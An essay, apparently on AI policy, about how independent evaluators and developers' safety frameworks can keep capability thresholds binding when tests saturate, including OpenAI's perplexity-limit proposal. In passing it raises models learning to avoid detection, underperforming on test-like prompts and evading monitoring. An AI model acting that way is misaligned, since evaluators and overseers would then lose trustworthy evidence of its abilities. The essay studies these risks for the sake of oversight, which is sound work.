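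Evaluators can reduce their dependence on AI companies for money more easily than for access. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free access and tokens. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside the lab. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that it probably doesn't need this contract to survive, but the people who run the contract will want to keep it.

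METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money is no longer the tightest limit on its capacity. By the earlier estimate, having people complete 20 month-long tasks would cost at most $3.2 million, less than 5% of that sum. But money can't extend a ten-day window before a release, and new staff and tasks take time to develop. METR is also an attractive target for attackers because it is a small organisation that holds several companies' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses.

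The objection about partial publication is harder to answer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. The article appeared two days before Anthropic announced its new terms. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) says OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

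That worry is legitimate, and METR considers it reasonable for developers to check for accidental leaks. But deeper access seems to bring heavier redaction. In the four-company pilot, METR reported that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. In the longer study at Anthropic, redactions covered most of the best evidence. For model reports, McCaslin and colleagues propose a public statement from an independent body that has seen the sensitive details. This would suit METR's reports too.

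Governments have their own interests. NIST says CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". When the centre published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it, in a statement on NIST's website, as proof that "American AI dominates". An institute with this mission might choose tests on which American models do well, or say less about those models' faults.

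DeepSeek V4 is an open model, so anyone can download it and repeat CAISI's tests, which makes political pressure on the results easier to detect. CAISI also credited the model with real strengths, which pure propaganda would probably have left out. Political pressure would be much harder to detect in classified tests of an unreleased American model, because outsiders can't repeat them. Institutes in several countries could help by testing the same model separately, since they are unlikely to share the same political interests.

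### Taking measurement out of developers' hands

Some critics want to stop developers from measuring their own models for publication. Under one proposal, a developer would submit its model through an API at least a week before release and say which benchmarks it wanted. An outside organisation would run them using a standard method and commit to publishing the results on launch day. If the developer preferred its own harness, the organisation would run the tests both ways and report both scores. Specialist bodies could cover coding, biology and hacking.

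Developers often run the same benchmark with different tools, numbers of attempts or even numbers of tasks, so readers compare published scores that are not comparable. Independent testing by a common method would fix this, and would also stop a company from quietly dropping a result it disliked. Car crash tests work similarly. Euro NCAP has rated cars by a common method since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers cooperate because good ratings help sell cars.

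Supporters of the proposal want non-profits funded by companies, governments and donors, so that no single funder could control them. A related plan in Tech Policy Press would have the Frontier Model Forum's founding members start a shared AI Assessment Fund. A pooled fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole unless someone outside it decided who got the money.

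A week is too short for an outside body to rule out dangerous capabilities, which takes long runs, expert attackers and a model without safeguards. The proposal suits ordinary benchmarks much better. METR could barely complete one time-horizon run in a week, and a standard harness may not bring out a model's best performance. The outside body would also need to confirm that the version it tested was the one the developer released.

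Testing just before release also comes after the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months. This matters most for AI research, where the danger could arise inside the company. METR made the related point about Sol that if later models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, evaluators will need deep access to internal systems to find out whether the models have improved or have only learned to avoid detection. An outside laboratory with an API connection could produce more trustworthy scores, but it could not tell which of these had happened.

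## How can a threshold be written so that it still binds when its tests saturate?

The safety framework has to state in advance what a developer must do when there is no good evidence left. Outside evaluators can tell readers how good the developer's evidence is, but they can't set that requirement.

A capability threshold describes a danger, and a test score is only an indicator of that danger. The novel-weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, refers to weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 and contains no test score.

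Suppose a company has only one indicator for such a threshold, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on a set of biology questions. Its next model scores 92%. The company could add the safeguards, or it could decide that the questions are too easy to show danger and stop using them. Dropping the questions may be reasonable, since harmless models might also score above 80%. But if the company doesn't replace them, no result can trigger the safeguards, and every later model will count as below the threshold.

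Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to fixed tests in October 2024. It reasoned that such tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. A threshold that names no test can still bind when tests saturate, but it leaves a great deal to judgement. Anthropic concedes that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

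### A warning level below the threshold

A developer can set a lower mark that a model should reach well before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches the mark, the developer must test more thoroughly and prepare its safeguards. The safety margin between the mark and the threshold has to cover both the ability that the test fails to bring out and the progress models make before the next test.

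Take an invented threshold of 40 hours, meaning that a model has a 50% chance of completing an attack that would take an expert that long. The company usually tests with a small token budget. A larger budget multiplies the measured time horizon by 7, as it did in AISI's hacking tests, and the company expects capability to double before it tests again. It should therefore set the warning at

40 ÷ (7 × 2) ≈ 2.9 hours.

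A model measured at 2.9 hours on the small budget may already reach 20 hours for an attacker who pays for more tokens, and its successor may reach 40 by the next test. Less favourable assumptions would put the mark below 2.9 hours.

| Assumptions | Total margin | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14 times | 2.9 hours |
| Six months between tests, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months | 22 times | 1.8 hours |
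| As above, but the true horizon could be 2.3 times the estimate | 32 times | 1.2 hours |
| Both changes | 51 times | 47 minutes |

The company can check for the warning with tasks of a few hours, which are much cheaper than tasks of 40 hours or more. But once a model has passed the warning, these short tasks will soon saturate, and the company will need other evidence of how far the model is from the threshold.

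A margin will set off many early alarms, and people will soon ignore a warning that every new model triggers. The best objection to a margin is that nobody knows how large it should be. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the factor of 7 will go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer from its original policy because the science could not support a precise figure. But uncertainty about the size is a poor reason to have no margin, since leaving it out amounts to using a factor of one.

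In the same revision, Anthropic turned a threshold for autonomous AI into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation instead of automatic safeguards. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, but does not set any. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in February 2025, has alert thresholds that flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. OpenAI's High level gives some warning of Critical, but the distance between them is not set.

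### Assuming that the model is over the threshold

A framework can also reverse the burden of proof, so that the safeguards apply unless the developer shows that the model is below the threshold. The developer can't show this with a saturated test, so the safeguards stay in place.

In the earlier example, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model passes the test 95% of the time. Suppose leaving a dangerous model unguarded would do 20 times as much harm as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If harmless models pass the test only half the time, a model that fails has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, and the company can leave the safeguards off. Once harmless models pass 90% of the time, a model that fails still has an 11% chance of being dangerous, so no test result can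 justify going without safeguards.

One drawback of this rule is that filters can block users' harmless work, as they did with Claude Fable 5. A more serious objection is that nobody can prove that no attacker will ever draw out a dangerous skill, so a strict version of the rule would keep the safeguards on forever. A workable version has to specify what evidence would be enough to lift them, and preferably let someone other than the developer judge that evidence.

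Anthropic has weakened the threshold rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. An earlier edition allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment had shown that they were enough. The 2026 policy requires Anthropic to discuss in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. A developer with no usable test could honestly say that it does not believe it has.

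Developers still bear some of the reversed burden of proof. The 2026 threshold for sabotage by AI systems applies as soon as it is "plausible" that they could cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic has also promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it has to make a case even if capability tests show nothing alarming. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at a critical level. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models at its advanced AI-research levels. OpenAI has applied its High safeguards to several models as a precaution, without proof that the models needed them.

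The consequences of crossing a threshold matter as much as how the developer detects it. The first version of Anthropic's policy promised a pause if the company could not add adequate safeguards in time, as GovAI notes. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if others do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The reasoning is plausible, but a company in a close race can now cross a threshold without being bound to stop, even if its tests work well.

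### Several kinds of evidence

A threshold with several indicators can still bind if one of them stops working. Suppose a company uses a benchmark, a trial with human participants, expert red teaming and records of real use. Suppose also that each flags a dangerous model 70% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Indicators needed to trigger safeguards | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
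|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 99% | 34% |
| Any two of four | 92% | 5% |
| All four | 24% | About 0.01% |

If the benchmark saturates and the company drops it, requiring two of the other three still catches 78% of dangerous models and flags about 3% of harmless ones.

Trials and red teaming cost far more than another benchmark, and a trial may finish after the release it was meant to inform. The figures in the table are also too optimistic, because the indicators' errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that performs below its ability when a prompt resembles a test could make both the benchmark and the red-teaming results wrong. And if a developer chooses how to combine the indicators after seeing the results, it can usually find a rule that puts its model below the threshold.

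Anthropic's AI-research threshold is met if its models could replace its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and better methods normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

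Neither condition depends on a particular benchmark, but both have been hard to apply. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model could greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if other obstacles kept the overall pace steady. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. This is coherent, but it means a steady trend can hide a large contribution from AI.

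OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, combines automated tests with deeper investigations such as expert red teaming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish what share of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. The share of research done by AI cannot exceed 100%, but a company would reach that limit only when it had fully automated its research, which is the danger being tracked, so the measure should stay useful until then.

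### Tests that expire

A framework could give every test an expiry date, after which a low score no longer counts as evidence that a model is safe. It would also have to name the test's replacement. METR released its larger time-horizon suite in January 2026 and by May could not reliably measure the best model with it, so even a six-month limit would have been too long. A test should therefore also expire as soon as a model known to be harmless passes it.

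The developer should run the old and new tests on some of the same models so that readers can see whether the new pass mark is more lenient. If no replacement test is ready, the threshold should count as crossed, because otherwise a developer could benefit from letting its tests expire without replacing them.

Developers would have to pay for new tests continually, including some that they never use. A deadline might also encourage bad replacements. A company could choose a test so hard that every model fails it, then present the failures as evidence of safety. An independent reviewer would need to confirm that the new test is easier than the dangerous task it stands for.

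Anthropic's policy has no such rule, and neither did the 2025 versions of the other two companies' frameworks. Anthropic once came close, with a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, but it dropped this in March 2025 because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Writing one gives staff a chance to notice that a test has saturated, but does not require them to replace it.

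### Levels above the first

A framework with a second, higher threshold still has one to enforce after a model crosses the first. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework separates models that accelerate AI research from models that automate it. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in April 2025 and kept High and Critical. Both GPT-6.2 models are at Critical, the top level, in hacking, so even a much stronger successor could not reach a higher one.

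In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI-research threshold in two, one for automating an entry-level researcher's work and one for dramatic acceleration. The current policy has only the more demanding threshold. A lower one would have given Anthropic a threshold to enforce while it argued about the higher one.

Each extra level needs its own description of the danger, its own safeguards, and tests that are ready before models reach it. The strongest objection to adding levels is that when a model crosses one threshold, the developer can play down the crossing by pointing out that the model is still below the next. To prevent this, each crossing has to bring new obligations, and the old ones have to stay in force.

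A threshold that combined all five designs might read like this:

> We will apply Level 1 safeguards to any model with a 50% chance of completing attacks that take an expert 40 hours. Once a model's measured horizon reaches 2.9 hours on our small token budget, we will prepare those safeguards and treat every later model as over the threshold. We can reverse this only if two of our three other kinds of evidence meet the conditions in the annex. Each test expires after four months, or sooner if a model known to be harmless passes it. We cannot use an expired test as evidence that a model is safe. We will apply Level 2 safeguards at 400 hours.

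A company could not return to weaker safeguards just because a test had become too easy, though it could still misjudge the annex or rewrite the whole text when it became inconvenient.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Developers could also look for a measure that no model can max out. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would pass each successive limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

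The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it earlier in November. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

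Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as the loss, or log-perplexity, enters the range from 0.70 to 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal that follows from this. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they had made some concrete advance in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the systems that monitor models by reading their written reasoning.

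Pachocki's range is narrow, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 49.7% to 50.7%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A model would take about 11 months to cross the range at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

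Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks. The most important is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

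Kaplan also warned that a developer could stay within the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

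Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

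Companies can't yet compare their figures either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 100, a model that splits it into 130 tokens has an average loss of 0.77 per token, while one that splits it into 160 has 0.63. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test text.

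### Does a measure without a ceiling solve saturation?

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, solves part of the problem because it can keep improving after a model has passed every hacking task. It can't improve forever, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

But someone still has to work out what level of loss is dangerous. Pachocki wrote of the capabilities expected in the proposed range, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. To find out, evaluators would have to test models for those capabilities, and the best models have saturated many of the tests.

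A link between loss and capability based on past models could also break. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over roughly the same period, METR's estimates of time horizons rose from minutes to hours. A danger level set from GPT-4's loss would have missed nearly all of that progress. Measurement error may partly explain why the loss figures changed so little, since OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens and the test set is small. The test set also comes from OpenAI's own code, so loss on it may be a poor predictor of whether a model could help with biology.

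Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, has no ceiling either, but its link with capability has already weakened. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so compute was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers now get much of their progress from later stages of training and from methods that the rules often leave out.

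Perplexity is more useful as a speed limit than as a danger threshold. Larsen and colleagues argue that not knowing how perplexity relates to danger matters less if there is already good reason to slow down, because a limit can then hold until monitoring improves, even if no one knows exactly what lies beyond it. They support the proposal but prefer others. They warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They also think that reinforcement learning on existing models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a developer could cross the AI-research threshold without reaching the perplexity limit.
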